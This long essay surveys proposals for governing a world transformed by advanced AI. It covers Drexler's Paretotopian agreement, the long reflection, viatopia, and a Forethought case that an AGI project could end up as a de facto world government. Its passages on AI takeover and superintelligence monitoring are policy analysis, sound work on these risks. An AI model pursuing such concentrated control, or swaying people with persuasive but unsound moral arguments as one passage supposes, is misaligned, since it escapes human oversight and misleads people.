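Drexler doesn't expect governments to adopt any of this soon. In the 2018 talk he said there was no overlap between realistic technologies and credible ones, meaning those that serious people will discuss. His plan begins with track two diplomacy, in which scholars, retired officials and other unofficial participants from rival countries discuss what their governments can't. They would start from milder possibilities, such as extensive automation and cheap solar power, and draft agreements as contingency plans. He predicted that "a hard shove from reality" would eventually discredit existing policy, and that leaders looking for an alternative would find one that experts in several countries already understood.

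The Pugwash conferences are a precedent for the first step. Scientists from both sides of the Cold War met there from 1957, and their discussions helped lead to later arms control treaties. But in a crisis, frightened leaders may choose one of the first-strike plans their general staffs will have written, even if a more cooperative plan is available.

In *AI-Driven Strategic Transformation*, Drexler describes how states could shift to defence late in the race. They keep competing while analysts study defensive systems and verification. When growing uncertainty convinces leaders that they can't count on winning, the companies and ministries that built the weapons start building the defences. He hopes this would win over institutions that might otherwise resist.

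*Coercive Cooperation* adds that one side could press the other to accept an agreement that benefits both. Drexler uses sample numbers to illustrate the choice between cooperating on defence and seeking domination. If both powers cooperate, each gets 95. If only one cooperates, it loses 100 and the other gains 100. If both seek domination, either might gain or lose 100. He argues that informed states with confidence in each other would cooperate. Yet if seeking domination is worth 0 on average when both do it, the powers are in a prisoner's dilemma, and better information alone would not get them out of it. Defences and verification would have to make a one-sided victory practically impossible.

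### Peace with no agency at the top

Drexler's scenario would not at first be a singleton, because the great powers keep their autonomy and no authority above them controls taxes or territory. He also rejects the idea of a single AI that decides what the future looks like. In a companion talk, *Reframing Superintelligence*, he describes AI as a growing collection of services that perform limited tasks for many users.

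The agreement could turn into a singleton, though. Drexler asserts that advanced AI in the right positions "can thwart anything". For example, he imagines it monitoring gene synthesis everywhere and intervening against anyone who tried to make a pandemic organism. He admits that this suggests dystopian prospects. Somebody would have to decide which organisms to forbid and act in countries that disagreed. If the parties gave this power to a joint body they could no longer overrule, they would create a singleton by treaty. If each state policed its own laboratories, there would be no singleton, but everyone's safety would depend on the most careless government.

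Other writers reject a central enforcer more firmly. *Gaming the Future* (2022), by Allison Duettmann, Christine Peterson and Mark Miller, treats civilization as a game that people improve through voluntary cooperation. The book's ninth chapter, Foresight Institute's *Welcome New Players*, extends this to AI systems and calls for a framework that can handle many intelligences with many goals. The three writers rely on secure computers and on defences that different parties run and cross-check, so that no one can gain everything by capturing one centre. Such a world would keep many of the outside correctives that a singleton lacks. It might still need a lot of surveillance if one person could build a weapon that kills millions, and being watched by many parties instead of one would not obviously make people freer.

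Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed defensive acceleration in his essay *My techno-optimism* (2023). He wants to speed up inventions that protect people without concentrating power, such as better vaccines, cleaner indoor air, secure software and tools for checking public claims. His proposal is a version of differential technological development, which Nielsen defines in *Notes on Differential Technological Development* (2024) as slowing dangerous technologies and accelerating those that increase safety.

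Buterin's approach needs no treaty, so a laboratory or a city can begin right away. Drexler's plan depends on agreement among the strongest states, but it also addresses the danger of one of them deploying an overwhelming army, which air filters can't stop. In 2025 Buterin also discussed an emergency brake. Large AI computers would need regular approval from several international bodies, which could withhold it to slow AI development worldwide for a year or two. So even a committed decentralist saw a possible use for a shared power that could stop everyone but give no other orders.

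### Goods that growth cannot supply

Some people want to be ahead of others, and growth can't put everyone ahead. Suppose party A starts with half of all resources and cares only about its share. Splitting the gains equally would keep its share at 50%, while a successful seizure would raise it to 90%. If a failed attempt would return A to 50%, then seizure is worth trying at any chance of success, however much resources grow.

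Drexler replies that an agreement could preserve the order of wealth while making everyone rich. He imagines billionaires with starships and the global poor with only orbital spacecraft. This could satisfy people who want to keep their rank, but it would not satisfy a rising power that wants to overtake its rival. Drexler concedes that the desire for power over others remains a problem. He adds that he may have undervalued "the joys of crushing an adversary" by assigning 100 to domination and 95 to cooperation.

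Others care how strangers live. A devout person may be distressed by blasphemy on the other side of the world, and an opponent of slavery still objects to it after she becomes rich. Abundance helps if one side can pay the other to change. When Parliament abolished slavery in most British colonies in 1833, it granted the slave owners £20 million, about 40% of the government's annual spending. The same sum would have been a tiny expense for a country a thousand times richer.

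But the money went to the owners, and none of it to the people they had enslaved. Most of the freed adults also had to keep working unpaid for their former owners for part of each week until 1838. The bargain suited those who took part in it. Payment also gives a party a reason to start doing something terrible, or to say that it will, so that it can sell a promise to stop.

### Threats that make everyone worse off

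In a trade, each side offers something the other wants, whereas in a threat, one side offers only to refrain from something the other hates. *Convergence and Compromise*, an essay by the philosopher William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse in MacAskill's *Better Futures* (2025), treats threats as a serious obstacle to reaching a very good future by bargaining. People with different values might each get most of what they want through trade. But if threats work, some people will spend resources preparing to do harm instead, and may do it to prove that they meant the threat.

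Drexler's test does not exclude extortion, because it compares each party's position with the present. Suppose A and B each start with half a unit of resources, the total grows a thousandfold, and A demands 90% of it. B would keep 100 units, 200 times what it had. If B resisted and failed, it would go back to half a unit. If B values resources logarithmically, it should resist only if it has a better than 77% chance of securing an equal split. Abundance gives A little reason to demand so much, but B also has little reason to refuse. A party that committed first to demanding the larger share could get it, and both would still be far better off than before.

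Strong defences would prevent A from credibly threatening invasion, but interceptors at the border wouldn't stop a government from threatening to create millions of suffering digital minds on its own territory unless a compassionate neighbour paid it. The parties could agree in advance never to pay and to punish anyone who made such threats, as Neyman's peacekeeping machine would. They would then need to inspect one another's computers and have some way to act on what they found, which would bring them closer to having a common enforcer.

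They would also have to define a threat. Drexler borrows the economist Thomas Schelling's distinction between warnings and threats. A warning tells a rival what the speaker would have reason to do anyway, such as defending itself if attacked, while a threat commits the speaker to a punishment it would rather not carry out. Drexler recommends warnings about the dangers of an arms race, which he thinks are more credible and less provocative. But a government that says it will build more weapons unless its rival accepts inspection could be giving a warning or making a threat, depending on what it would have done otherwise, which its rival can't observe.

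### Whose position the agreement protects

Drexler wants terms that the American military, the Chinese Communist Party and billionaires would accept, and that would also make the rural poor well off. The first three could wreck an agreement, so it's sensible to ask what they would accept. But a rule that nobody may lose gives a veto to everyone who benefits from an existing injustice. A dictator, for example, would have to be at least as well off as he is now, and part of what he enjoys is the obedience of people who can't remove him.

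In the 2018 talk, Drexler said that preserving relative status while easing oppression is a challenging task. He said that one can describe situations in which oppression is reduced in a stable way, but he did not describe one. Perhaps a ruler who no longer feared invasion or poverty would have less reason to jail his critics. Some rulers do repress out of fear, but others would use their new wealth to repress more thoroughly. In *Toward Resisting AI-Enabled Authoritarianism* (2025), Philip Torr, Julia Morse, Robert Trager and others argue that face recognition, automated censorship and predictive policing already strengthen authoritarian rule.

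Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* suggests that the United States could promise to share the benefits of AI and respect other countries' sovereignty, so that those countries would feel less need to race. It also discusses the risk of autocracies coming to dominate the world, and recommends communication tools that governments would find hard to censor. A government that had been promised full sovereignty might see distributing those tools as a breach of that promise.

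Defensive stability would strengthen such a government further. If every country could stop every army, no neighbour could overthrow it by invading, as Vietnam overthrew the Khmer Rouge in Cambodia in 1979. Ideas, trade and migrants might still cross the borders, so the agreement would leave more outside pressure for reform than a singleton would, but only where rulers allowed it. An end date would give later generations a chance to renegotiate the terms, but it would do less for people whose rulers had used the time before then to secure their power.

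In a Paretotopian agreement, the founders could offer rulers security in exchange for a right to emigrate, access for inspectors to prisons, and an uncensored channel to the outside world. There is a precedent in the Helsinki Final Act, which thirty-five states signed in 1975. Soviet leaders wanted it because it recognized the existing borders of Europe as inviolable, and to get it they accepted human rights commitments they did not intend to keep. Dissidents in Moscow and Prague then formed groups to publicize the violations. Their governments imprisoned many of them, but could no longer dismiss the standard as foreign, since they had signed it themselves.

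The Soviet government began to honour some of these commitments only in the late 1980s, when its economy was stagnating and Mikhail Gorbachev wanted better relations with the West. A dictatorship with a thousand times its present resources would face much less such pressure. The other parties would therefore need to secure its concessions before the wealth arrived, while it still had something to gain by making them.

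## The long reflection and the rules it would need

Drexler's agreement would let rivals keep their existing aims. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill hope people would use a period of secure peace to work out which aims are worth having. They call this period the long reflection, and they want it to come before any irreversible step.

### Safety first, irreversible choices last

In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord divides humanity's future into three phases. People first reach existential security, a condition in which the risk of extinction or permanent ruin is low and stays low. They then take their time to reflect on what they want. In the third phase, they pursue it on a grand scale, for example by settling other stars or redesigning human biology. Ord wants people to be confident about the broad shape of their goal before each bold step, but they need not be certain about every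 detail.

In *What We Owe the Future* (2022), MacAskill writes of a long reflection lasting "many centuries". Felix Stocker's *Reflecting on the Long Reflection* (2020) quotes an interview in which MacAskill imagined ten billion people debating for 10,000 years. If civilization could last a billion years, that delay would take up 0.001% of its time. Other things being equal, the delay would be worthwhile if it improved the eventual choice by more than 0.001%.

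They want to wait because intelligent and confident people have often been wrong. MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, who thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, MacAskill added that if the Nazis had won the war, people would now regard the absence of Jews as moral progress. People's satisfaction with their values is therefore poor evidence that those values are right.

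### Five rules

Neither philosopher has drafted a legal code for the period, but it could hardly work without at least five rules.

| Rule | What it prevents | Whom it constrains |
|---|---|---|
| No war | One side ending the debate by conquest, or destroying civilization | Governments and armed groups |
| No settlement of space by whoever gets there first | Early colonists deciding who owns the rest of the universe | Governments, companies and individuals able to launch ships |
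| No irreversible change to minds or values | One generation creating descendants who cannot want anything else | Parents, doctors, AI developers, and governments that would condition their citizens |
| Free speech | Rulers or majorities suppressing an argument before others hear it | Mainly governments |
| Debate that rewards argument over force | Views winning because their holders are richer, more numerous or better at deception | Large states, wealthy donors, politicians and makers of persuasive AI |

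Space needs a rule even if nobody fights over it. A ship travelling at a tenth of the speed of light would stay ahead of any equally fast ship sent to recall it, and its passengers could found a slave society around another star. According to Reason magazine's review, *What We Owe the Future Is Liberalism*, MacAskill worries that the first settlers' laws could determine who may use other worlds. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids governments to claim territory in space but gives nobody the power to stop a launch.

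The rule about minds needs a limit, because ordinary life also changes people irreversibly. People can't unlearn how to read, for example, and nobody wants to postpone literacy. The rule makes better sense if it covers only changes that a whole population could not reverse later. It would then allow a couple to choose an embryo with a lower risk of heart disease, but forbid a government to alter every embryo to make its citizens obedient, since those citizens would have no wish to restore what they had lost.

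The fifth rule is the hardest to enforce, because somebody must judge what counts as an argument. MacAskill's main example of moral progress is the campaign against slavery, and one of its pioneers was the Quaker Benjamin Lay. In 1738 Lay ran a sword through a hollowed-out book at a Quaker meeting and splashed slaveholders with red juice from a bladder inside it. The Quakers threw him out, but twenty years later their Philadelphia meeting voted to discipline members who bought or sold slaves. A moderator who insisted on calm, reasoned discussion would have removed Lay too. The rule is safer if it forbids violence, bribery and deception but allows bad manners.

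Ord hopes that a modest authority could do all this. He warns that a single world state might lead to global totalitarianism or lock in bad values, and he would prefer the minimum set of binding rules needed to stop one or two countries from endangering everyone. But to last a thousand years, those rules would have to restrain the strongest country even in its most reckless decade. An arrangement that could do this would come very close to meeting Bostrom's definition of a singleton, whether or not anyone called it a government.

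The long reflection would also have to work without a superintelligent enforcer. Replying to Wei Dai's *The Long (Self-)Correction* (2026), an online post about human flaws, Ord confirmed that he had meant the reflection to come before superintelligence. The rules would then include a ban on building superintelligence, so a machine like Neyman's could not enforce them. Human officials would have to, and the arrangement would have to survive their quarrels and their replacement over many generations.

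### A morally exploratory world

MacAskill wants a "morally exploratory" world with many different societies, some of them perhaps in charter cities, which are new cities with their own laws. People could speak freely. They could also move between societies, and their moves would show which societies served them well, much as in Nozick's framework. But he would also restrict how the societies compete.

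A society may grow because its members have more children, more money or a better army, but MacAskill points out that none of these shows its values are better. He wants reason, reflection, empathy and persuasion to decide which values spread. To stop one culture from overwhelming the others, he suggests international limits on how populous a country may become, much as governments stop one company from dominating a market.

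A population limit would conflict with free movement. India and China would both already exceed a ceiling of 15% of the world's people. If a smaller country with excellent laws attracted enough migrants to reach the ceiling, it would have to turn others away, so migration would stop providing evidence about its laws just when that evidence was clearest. If the country grew through births instead, the enforcer would have to limit births, which many people would find intolerable.

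Competition law offers a gentler remedy, since regulators can break up a company instead of forbidding it to grow. A country at the ceiling could split into two states with the same laws and separate armies, and both could keep admitting people. The two might still act together in a conflict, so the enforcer would have to watch alliances as well as population.

### The lock-in paradox and viatopia

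MacAskill accepts that an exploratory world would not survive unrestrained competition, because the ideologies with the most military power would eventually suppress the rest. People must therefore lock in some institutions and ideas to prevent a more thorough lock-in of values. He calls this the lock-in paradox.

A permanent rule can keep other choices open. A permanent ban on closing newspapers, for example, would leave open all the changes that people might demand after reading them. However, founders who lock in a procedure usually lock in some of their moral views too. In a February 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, MacAskill compared his aim to the US Constitutional Convention of 1787. In his view, the delegates locked in a process of deliberation that allowed experiments, rather than a particular outcome. But the same delegates also barred Congress from banning the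 import of slaves before 1808.

By the time of the interview, MacAskill treated the long reflection as one possible form of a wider idea, viatopia. Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), which appeared in January, defines this as a state of society from which people are on track for a near-best future, whatever that turns out to be. MacAskill compares it to high ground, which lost travellers can climb to see the land even if they don't know where they should be going.

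MacAskill contrasts this approach with two rivals. Utopians design a final society, and later generations usually find the design appalling. Protopians, whose name comes from the futurist Kevin Kelly, solve the most urgent problems one by one. MacAskill thinks this gives too little guidance when superintelligence brings many huge problems at once. For example, people might have to choose between speeding up AI to cure diseases and slowing it down to gain wisdom and security.

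To describe a viatopia, MacAskill borrows from the philosopher John Rawls, who listed goods that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that societies have similar needs, including wealth, scientific knowledge, the ability to avoid war and a very low risk of catastrophe. He adds that, to help a society choose its direction, people should be able and willing to reflect on their values, and better arguments should win over time.

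The lock-in paradox reappears among these conditions. MacAskill wants a wide variety of futures to remain possible, but he also wants the structures of viatopia to be stable enough that they "cannot be easily overturned". In one possible future, people decide the structures are a mistake and abolish them. Greater stability makes that harder. MacAskill calls the list of conditions provisional and does not say how hard the structures should be to overturn. If people could overturn them with great effort, the society would keep some ability to correct itself.

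In the interview with Wiblin, MacAskill also disagreed with some people who worry about existential risk and want very few actors, perhaps only one, to guide the world through the danger. He said that any single actor probably has mistaken moral views and might keep them even after reflecting. He added that people who gain supreme power are often cruel, and that they stop hearing the criticism from equals that might improve their views.

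He would therefore rather have a coalition of democracies build superintelligence than have one country build it alone. Any one democracy might become authoritarian, but he thinks it unlikely that all of them would. If five countries each had an independent 10% chance of becoming authoritarian, the chance that at least three would is below 1%. But democracies have often fallen in waves, as they did in Europe between the world wars, so the real risk would be higher.

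### A regime that might never let go

Hanson (2021) argues in *Long reflection is crazy bad idea* that the long reflection would require far more control than its supporters admit, because irreversible change is common. Many people make small choices in the same direction, which add up within a few decades to a change that nobody could practically reverse. The decline of small languages is an example. Parents speak Spanish or Mandarin to their children to help them find work, and a smaller language dies out although nobody intended it. Preventing all such changes for centuries would take much more power than preventing nuclear war, and Hanson says that this really would be a world government.

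He expects the inhabitants to change as well. Many who grew up in a static world of discussion would come to see it as proper and even ideal. If ending the regime required a strong consensus, any small group could veto the change, and the regime might continue forever.

Japan's history gives this worry some support. In the 1630s the shogun's government forbade its subjects to leave the country on pain of death and expelled most Europeans. The restrictions lasted more than two hundred years, a time of almost unbroken peace. The government lifted them only after American warships arrived in 1853, and a singleton would face no such outside pressure.

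Ord replied in 2026 that critics such as Hanson were attacking a straw man. He and MacAskill had proposed holding back only radical steps, such as building superintelligence or spreading across the galaxy, not banning all new technology until the reflection was over. Hanson accepts that people might slow change in a few areas for a limited time.

This reply removes much of the objection, but some gradual changes could settle the future as firmly as sending out a fleet of starships. Suppose people came to rely on the same AI adviser for every moral question. No single conversation would be irreversible, yet after three generations few people might be able to judge the adviser's answers. An enforcer that banned only dramatic steps would let this happen, and policing gradual changes as well would give it the powers Hanson fears. Ord expects most traps to develop slowly enough for people to learn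 about them and avoid them. That is plausible for something like climate change, which scientists can measure, but less so when the change affects the judgement people would need to notice it.

Hanson returned to the subject in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, written when MacAskill's book appeared in 2022. He warns that any power able to promote a long reflection and limit competition between nations could itself freeze values, and he says MacAskill doesn't consider this risk. MacAskill does acknowledge that his plan requires some lock-in, but acknowledging this doesn't limit the enforcer. Hanson also doubts that expert deliberation has changed values much in the past. If he is right, centuries of debate might achieve little, and people would learn more from the variety of societies than from the arguments.

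### Who would accept the delay

Stocker doubts that people could reach the reflection without first making some of the choices they were supposed to reflect on. To remove the risk of nuclear war, they might need a global government or one power with a monopoly on nuclear weapons, and either could be impossible to undo. MacAskill hoped that people with enhanced intelligence might take part in the debate, but whether to enhance human beings is one of the questions to be debated. EA Forum's *Long reflection* notes that it may therefore make little sense to treat safety and reflection as distinct stages. Ord concedes that putting safety before reflection is a simplification, but he still thinks it roughly right, because people should deal with current dangers and build good defences before they start to reflect.

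Stocker also asks why 500 generations would sacrifice their own interests for descendants further from them in time than the pyramid builders are from us. How much they would sacrifice depends on what the rules forbid. Under Ord's version, people could still grow richer and develop specialized tools to cure diseases. But about 60 million people die every year. If a superintelligence could prevent most of those deaths and specialized tools could not, a thousand-year delay would result in tens of billions of preventable deaths.

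A dying woman would have a strong complaint against philosophers who wanted more time before superintelligence is built. Ord answers that developing it carries a grave risk that people don't have to take. This is a good reason to wait until somebody knows how to build it safely, but a weaker reason to wait until people have also worked out what the best future would be, which might take far longer.

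The delay might be short if answering moral questions required only more computation. Stocker considers an estimate that all human thinking so far amounts to about 10³⁶ operations, while a planet-sized computer could perform 10⁴² every second. Such a computer could repeat all that thinking in a millionth of a second. But people would have to build it first, and they could make irreversible mistakes in the meantime.

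A race to settle space could also end the delay early, because the more likely it seemed that some group would go, the less the others would gain by waiting. Stocker concludes that only authoritarian institutions could prevent this. His conclusion is too strong for starships, which are hard to hide, so an enforcer could watch launch sites and shipyards and leave everyone else alone. His conclusion is more convincing for secret work on AI or human genes, which could go on in an ordinary building.

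Finally, Stocker questions whether the debate has an answer. He follows the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who held that good things can be incompatible. Athens valued wide participation in politics and Sparta valued discipline and service, and no city could have had both in full. If Berlin was right, the debate might never settle on one ideal society, although people could still learn which societies are cruel. MacAskill allows for this outcome, and Reason reports that he thinks trade between people with different visions might be enough.

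### How people's values could get worse

More time helps only if people use it well, and Wei Dai thinks people are too flawed for us to count on that. He argues that they are bad at philosophy and don't realize how bad they are. They often adopt moral views to gain status, and they are easily swayed by flattery, hero worship and plausible theories. He proposes the name "Long Self-Correction" because people would have to repair themselves as well as think, and might fail. Their values could gradually become terrible during the debate, or they could end it early because they all felt sure of the answer. Dai therefore thinks humanity would be secure only once the correction was largely finished.

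In online comments, Dai raised similar doubts about viatopia. MacAskill wants better arguments to win, but people disagree strongly about which arguments are better. AI could make this worse, because training works best where developers can check answers quickly, as they can in mathematics and programming but not in philosophy. An AI might learn to produce convincing moral arguments before sound ones. MacAskill hopes for AI systems that help users reflect without promoting a particular moral view. According to Dai, nobody could be sure a system was doing this without a much better understanding of good philosophical reasoning.

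Some people might not want to reflect at all. *David Althaus's shortform* suggests that religious or political fanatics might regard giving up their beliefs as the greatest possible evil. They might use advanced AI to try to make the world fit their beliefs instead.

Ord agrees with much of Dai's diagnosis and regards self-correction as part of the long reflection. He is optimistic because people have made great moral progress over three thousand years, even though few of them were free to think about moral questions. He would continue the same messy process of philosophy, politics, religion and civil society, and he is wary of replacing it with a formal one that might get stuck. An informal process also has less for a faction to capture.

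Dai bases his hopes on the same record, but he calls the progress mysterious. If nobody knows what caused it, we can't be sure that the five rules would preserve the cause. Schliesser (2022), in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3*, gives an uncomfortable example. MacAskill admires the Hundred Schools of Thought, a time when rival philosophies competed in ancient China, but historians also call it the Warring States period. It ended in 221 BC, when one state conquered the rest, and the new empire burned many of the rival schools' books.

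Schliesser criticizes MacAskill for paying too little attention to the institutions that prevent empires and keep cultures diverse. He does not recommend war as a source of variety, and he mentions other possible sources, including the division of labour and freedom of speech. In a long reflection, the enforcer would have to end wars without suppressing schools of thought the way the Chinese empire did.

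### Conscience and consent

Schliesser's other objection, in *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), is political. He writes that MacAskill and his movement presume to legislate for humanity without authority or consent from the living, let alone from future people. He takes up Kukathas's concern for conscience and points out that MacAskill's book pays it little attention, although Lay appealed to conscience when he attacked slavery. MacAskill wants open-minded and exploratory values to guide the future, but real moral variety includes closed-minded people who would rather not explore. Schliesser predicts that those who feel ignored will become indignant and resist.

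MacAskill could reply that he has only written a book, and Schliesser grants that MacAskill proposes nothing illegal. But that reply would fail once an enforcer applied the rules to people who had never read the book. A woman might believe, for example, that God has already revealed how people should live. The enforcer could let her ignore the debate, keep her faith and teach it to others, but it could not let her act on a religious duty to settle another planet. Stopping her might be right, since most laws override somebody's conscience, but she could reasonably ask who had given the enforcer that authority.

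Governments could hold a referendum on the rules. This would give the rules some authority over the people who voted, but much less over people born five hundred years later, unless they too had a real chance to end the arrangement.

### Who decides that the reflection is over

Requiring unanimity would create the veto that Hanson fears, since one contented group could keep everyone else waiting. Majority voting avoids this but makes it more likely that the reflection ends too early. People can reconsider a decision to wait, but they can't recall the ships once they have left. Suppose they vote every 25 years for a thousand years, and each vote has a 2% chance of wrongly ending the reflection. The chance that at least one of the 40 votes does so is 55%.

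If ending the reflection required two successive votes, and the errors were independent, the chance would fall to about 1.5%. But the errors would not be independent, because parents pass on their opinions to their children. A longer gap between the votes would help, but it would also delay a change that people were right to want.

Letting experts decide when to end the reflection would create a conflict of interest. Stocker asks why anyone would want to stop a collective philosophy project that had lasted 10,000 years, and the people working on it would be the least likely to want to. An AI judge would have no career to protect, but people would need to know that it reasoned well about values, and Dai thinks nobody yet knows how to check that.

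Ord's version reduces the problem because the reflection doesn't have to end on a single day. People would assess radical technologies separately and adopt those they judged worth the risk. They might allow much longer lives after one century and superintelligence after five centuries, while still forbidding voyages to other stars. One commenter on *The Long (Self-)Correction* suggested lowering the stakes further by never pursuing a set of values to its limit, and by starting with changes that almost everyone accepts, such as ending poverty.

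Making decisions one at a time would let people learn from each before making the next, but each decision could also change the people who make later ones. If people allowed themselves to live for a thousand years, the voters who later decided about superintelligence might be more patient than people are now. They might also still hold the opinions they formed in their first thirty years, with no younger majority to outvote them.

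## World governance with an expiry date

An order meant to be temporary needs somebody to end it. Its founders could arrange this by writing an end date into its rules before it has any power. MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, his colleague at Forethought, recommend doing this for a world government that might arise unplanned.

### How an AI project could become a world government

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) is about the first project to build artificial general intelligence. MacAskill and Hadshar argue that whoever runs this project could end up governing the world in practice. They reason as follows:

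1. If the builders can align their AI, they have to decide whom it obeys. The obvious choice is a written constitution, with the project's governing board above it to settle unclear cases and change the text.
2. The AI takes over AI research, and each generation helps to build a better one sooner. If this "intelligence explosion" is large enough, it soon produces superintelligence.
3. The board now controls systems far better than anyone else's. It might automate more than 99% of the economy, raise an army quickly, disarm other powers without bloodshed and stop rivals from building a superintelligence of their own.
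4. From then on, the board decides what happens to the world. It could give power away, for example by publishing the AI for anyone to copy, but nobody could make it do so.

MacAskill and Hadshar call the third step speculative. It depends on an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts a long time and needs little from outsiders. A six-month lead gives the leader a commercial advantage if AI improves at a steady pace, but if those six months contain as much progress as the previous twenty years, a rival may never catch up. If the leader still has to buy its chips from abroad, though, the suppliers can demand a share of control.

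The outcome also depends on who builds the AI. A company is the least likely to end up governing the world, because its own government can monitor and seize it. If a single country leads, others can threaten war or withhold chipmaking equipment until they get access. A coalition is the hardest to stop, since it has more armies, could include the whole chip supply chain and faces fewer opponents. MacAskill and Hadshar still prefer a coalition, accepting a greater chance of a world government in return for a better one.

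### What they recommend

MacAskill and Hadshar hold their recommendations weakly, claiming only that the danger of an accidental world government makes each one more attractive. They want governments in charge because a company's AI might obey its chief executive or its largest shareholders. They also expect that a government would take over a private project anyway, in haste and without allies.

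They want several governments because one might turn authoritarian. In their simplified model, any democratic leader has a 20% chance of wanting to seize the project. If a seizure needs four leaders to conspire, the chance falls to 0.2⁴, or 0.16%. The real chance is higher because democracies tend to fall together. The model also assumes that no government could seize the project alone.

MacAskill's own draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives the United States 52% of the votes, enough to win most decisions by itself. Eight other founding members, including Britain, Japan and the Netherlands, share 15%. Countries that keep the project's rules share 10%, and new members can buy the remaining 23%. Major decisions, such as changing the AI's constitution, need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders.

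Companies may also buy shares, but without votes. If they bought all 23% and only countries' shares counted, the United States would hold 52 of 77 votes, or 67.5%, just over two-thirds. The only check on it would be the requirement that the founders agree, which the treaty text at the end of MacAskill's note omits. He expects many of his details to be wrong, and an error here would matter a great deal.

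MacAskill and Hadshar would limit the coalition to democracies. They think the United States would refuse to share power with the whole world and might go ahead alone if others insisted on it. They also argue that going from one ruler to a hundred million represented citizens multiplies the number of people with a say by 100 million, while including all eight billion people multiplies it by only another 80. But the number of people is a poor measure of moral diversity, because a hundred million people with similar schools and newspapers may have fewer disagreements than a few thousand people from distant cultures.

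MacAskill and Hadshar also cite a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of respondents approved of having a strong leader or the armed forces run their country, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join the project. They take this as a sign that a global democracy might be more likely to turn authoritarian.

The gap matters, but respondents were judging ways to govern their own countries, and their answers don't show how their governments would vote in a world body. India has about two-fifths of the people in the 24 countries, so if the 64% is weighted by population, it largely reflects Indian opinion. The survey did not include China or Russia. The 31% isn't reassuring either, because Hitler became chancellor less than three months after his party won 33% of the vote in an election.

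Countries outside the coalition would need benefits and assurances. A government that expects its rivals to rule the world has a reason to steal their AI, cut corners on safety to catch up, or bomb their data centres. The draft treaty offers outsiders a share of the profits, cheap access to AI and a promise to respect their sovereignty if they stop training the most advanced models. Outsiders would have to believe the coalition will still keep this promise when it can break it without risk.

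### Replies and later work

Both notes belong to Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026), which describes most of the work as coming from a line of research that its authors don't plan to pursue further. Hadshar later discussed the work on a Forethought podcast. Forethought's *Articles by William MacAskill* lists no revised version up to late June 2026.

MacAskill seems ambivalent about concentrating AI development in a single project. In his August 2025 essay for Forethought, he concluded that plans to do this for safety looked worse once he considered the quality of the long-term future. By January 2026 he tentatively thought an international project was the best feasible option, although he still worried about bureaucracy and concentrated power.

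One online commenter rejected the whole approach, arguing that any superintelligence would lead to an AI takeover. Even if it obeyed its human masters, he argued, they could soon make themselves as intelligent as the machine and cease to be human. He thought people would remain in charge only if the AI gave them the means to prevent another AI and then deleted itself. Both the enforcer and its board would then have an expiry date, but the people who held those means would need a government of their own.

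### Why votes would be fixed

MacAskill and Hadshar also recommend giving each country a fixed share of the votes, because copying digital minds could make populations grow very fast. Suppose votes follow population, and country A has 50 million citizens, B has 30 million and C has 20 million. If all of C's citizens are digital minds, C can double its population by copying them.

| | A (millions) | B (millions) | C (millions) | C's share of the population | C's share if votes are fixed |
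|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50 | 30 | 20 | 20% | 20% |
| After one doubling | 50 | 30 | 40 | 33% | 20% |
| After two doublings | 50 | 30 | 80 | 50% | 20% |
| After three doublings | 50 | 30 | 160 | 67% | 20% |

After three doublings C has a two-thirds majority, which would be enough even for major decisions. C might need only enough computers to add voters, whereas a human baby takes about eighteen years to become one. The voting rule would start a race to copy citizens, because A and B would have to copy their own just to keep their influence.

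Giving every country one vote would prevent this race, but about a hundred small countries would each have at least 100 times as much voting power per person as the United States. MacAskill and Hadshar therefore want each country's votes to roughly match its population at the start and then stay fixed.

They acknowledge that fixed votes could become very unequal. After three doublings, C would have 160 million citizens but still only 20% of the votes, so each citizen of A would have eight times the voting power of a citizen of C. After ten doublings, the ratio would be 1,024 to one. A and B might think this fair if C had made the copies to gain power, but the copies would have done nothing wrong.

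Britain kept its parliamentary seats fixed for centuries while its population shifted. In 1831 Old Sarum, a hill with almost no inhabitants, still elected two members of Parliament, while Manchester, with more than 100,000 people, elected none. Parliament abolished many such seats in 1832, after riots and a threat to create enough new lords to outvote the opponents of reform. Renegotiating the votes after a few years would limit this mismatch, provided the members with too many votes agreed to give some up.

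### Laws that end unless somebody renews them

A law with a reauthorization clause ends on a set date unless its supporters win a vote to renew it. They can't keep it just by blocking or delaying a repeal vote, as they could with an ordinary law. In an essay for Forethought, MacAskill recommends such clauses for all major new laws and institutions, with a term of perhaps twenty years. He thinks they make the most sense where people don't yet know enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems or the ownership of space.

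He quotes Thomas Jefferson's 1789 letter to James Madison, which claims that "no society can make a perpetual constitution, or even a perpetual law". Jefferson thought that the earth belongs to the living. He calculated from mortality tables that half the adults alive at any moment would be dead in about nineteen years, so he wanted every law to expire after that time. He thought that letting each generation repeal the laws it dislikes was no substitute, because factions, bribery and private interests often prevent a majority from getting its way.

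Madison replied the following year. He feared a gap between one government and the next, and violent struggles over property as the date approached. He added that the dead leave benefits as well as burdens, so their descendants may fairly inherit a debt from a war that made them free. The gap he feared would be a serious problem for a world peacekeeper, because countries could start rearming as soon as its authority ended if nobody had agreed on a successor.

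Jefferson's number would also need revising. If people lived for a thousand years, half the adults might still be alive after several centuries, and digital minds might never die. His method would then give a very long term, even if these people and minds changed their opinions faster than we do.

MacAskill suggests that a law could instead expire after the world's computers have done a set amount of computation, since fast digital minds might do centuries of thinking in a few calendar years. Suppose computers perform one unit of computation in the first year and a law lasts for 100 units. If computing capacity stays the same, the law lasts a century. If capacity doubles every year, the total reaches 63 units after six years and 127 after seven, so the law expires during the seventh year.

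However, anyone who controlled the computers would also control this clock. A board that wanted to stay in power could limit computing or hide some of it, and its opponents could run pointless calculations to end the law sooner. If the law ended after twenty years or 100 units, whichever came first, the board could not extend its term this way, but its opponents could still shorten it.

### A convention before it is too late

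Another of MacAskill's proposals in the series would have governments agree in advance on a threshold for the start of the intelligence explosion, and meet once AI crossed it. A panel of experts would decide when that had happened, guided by tests of AI ability, investment figures and economic data.

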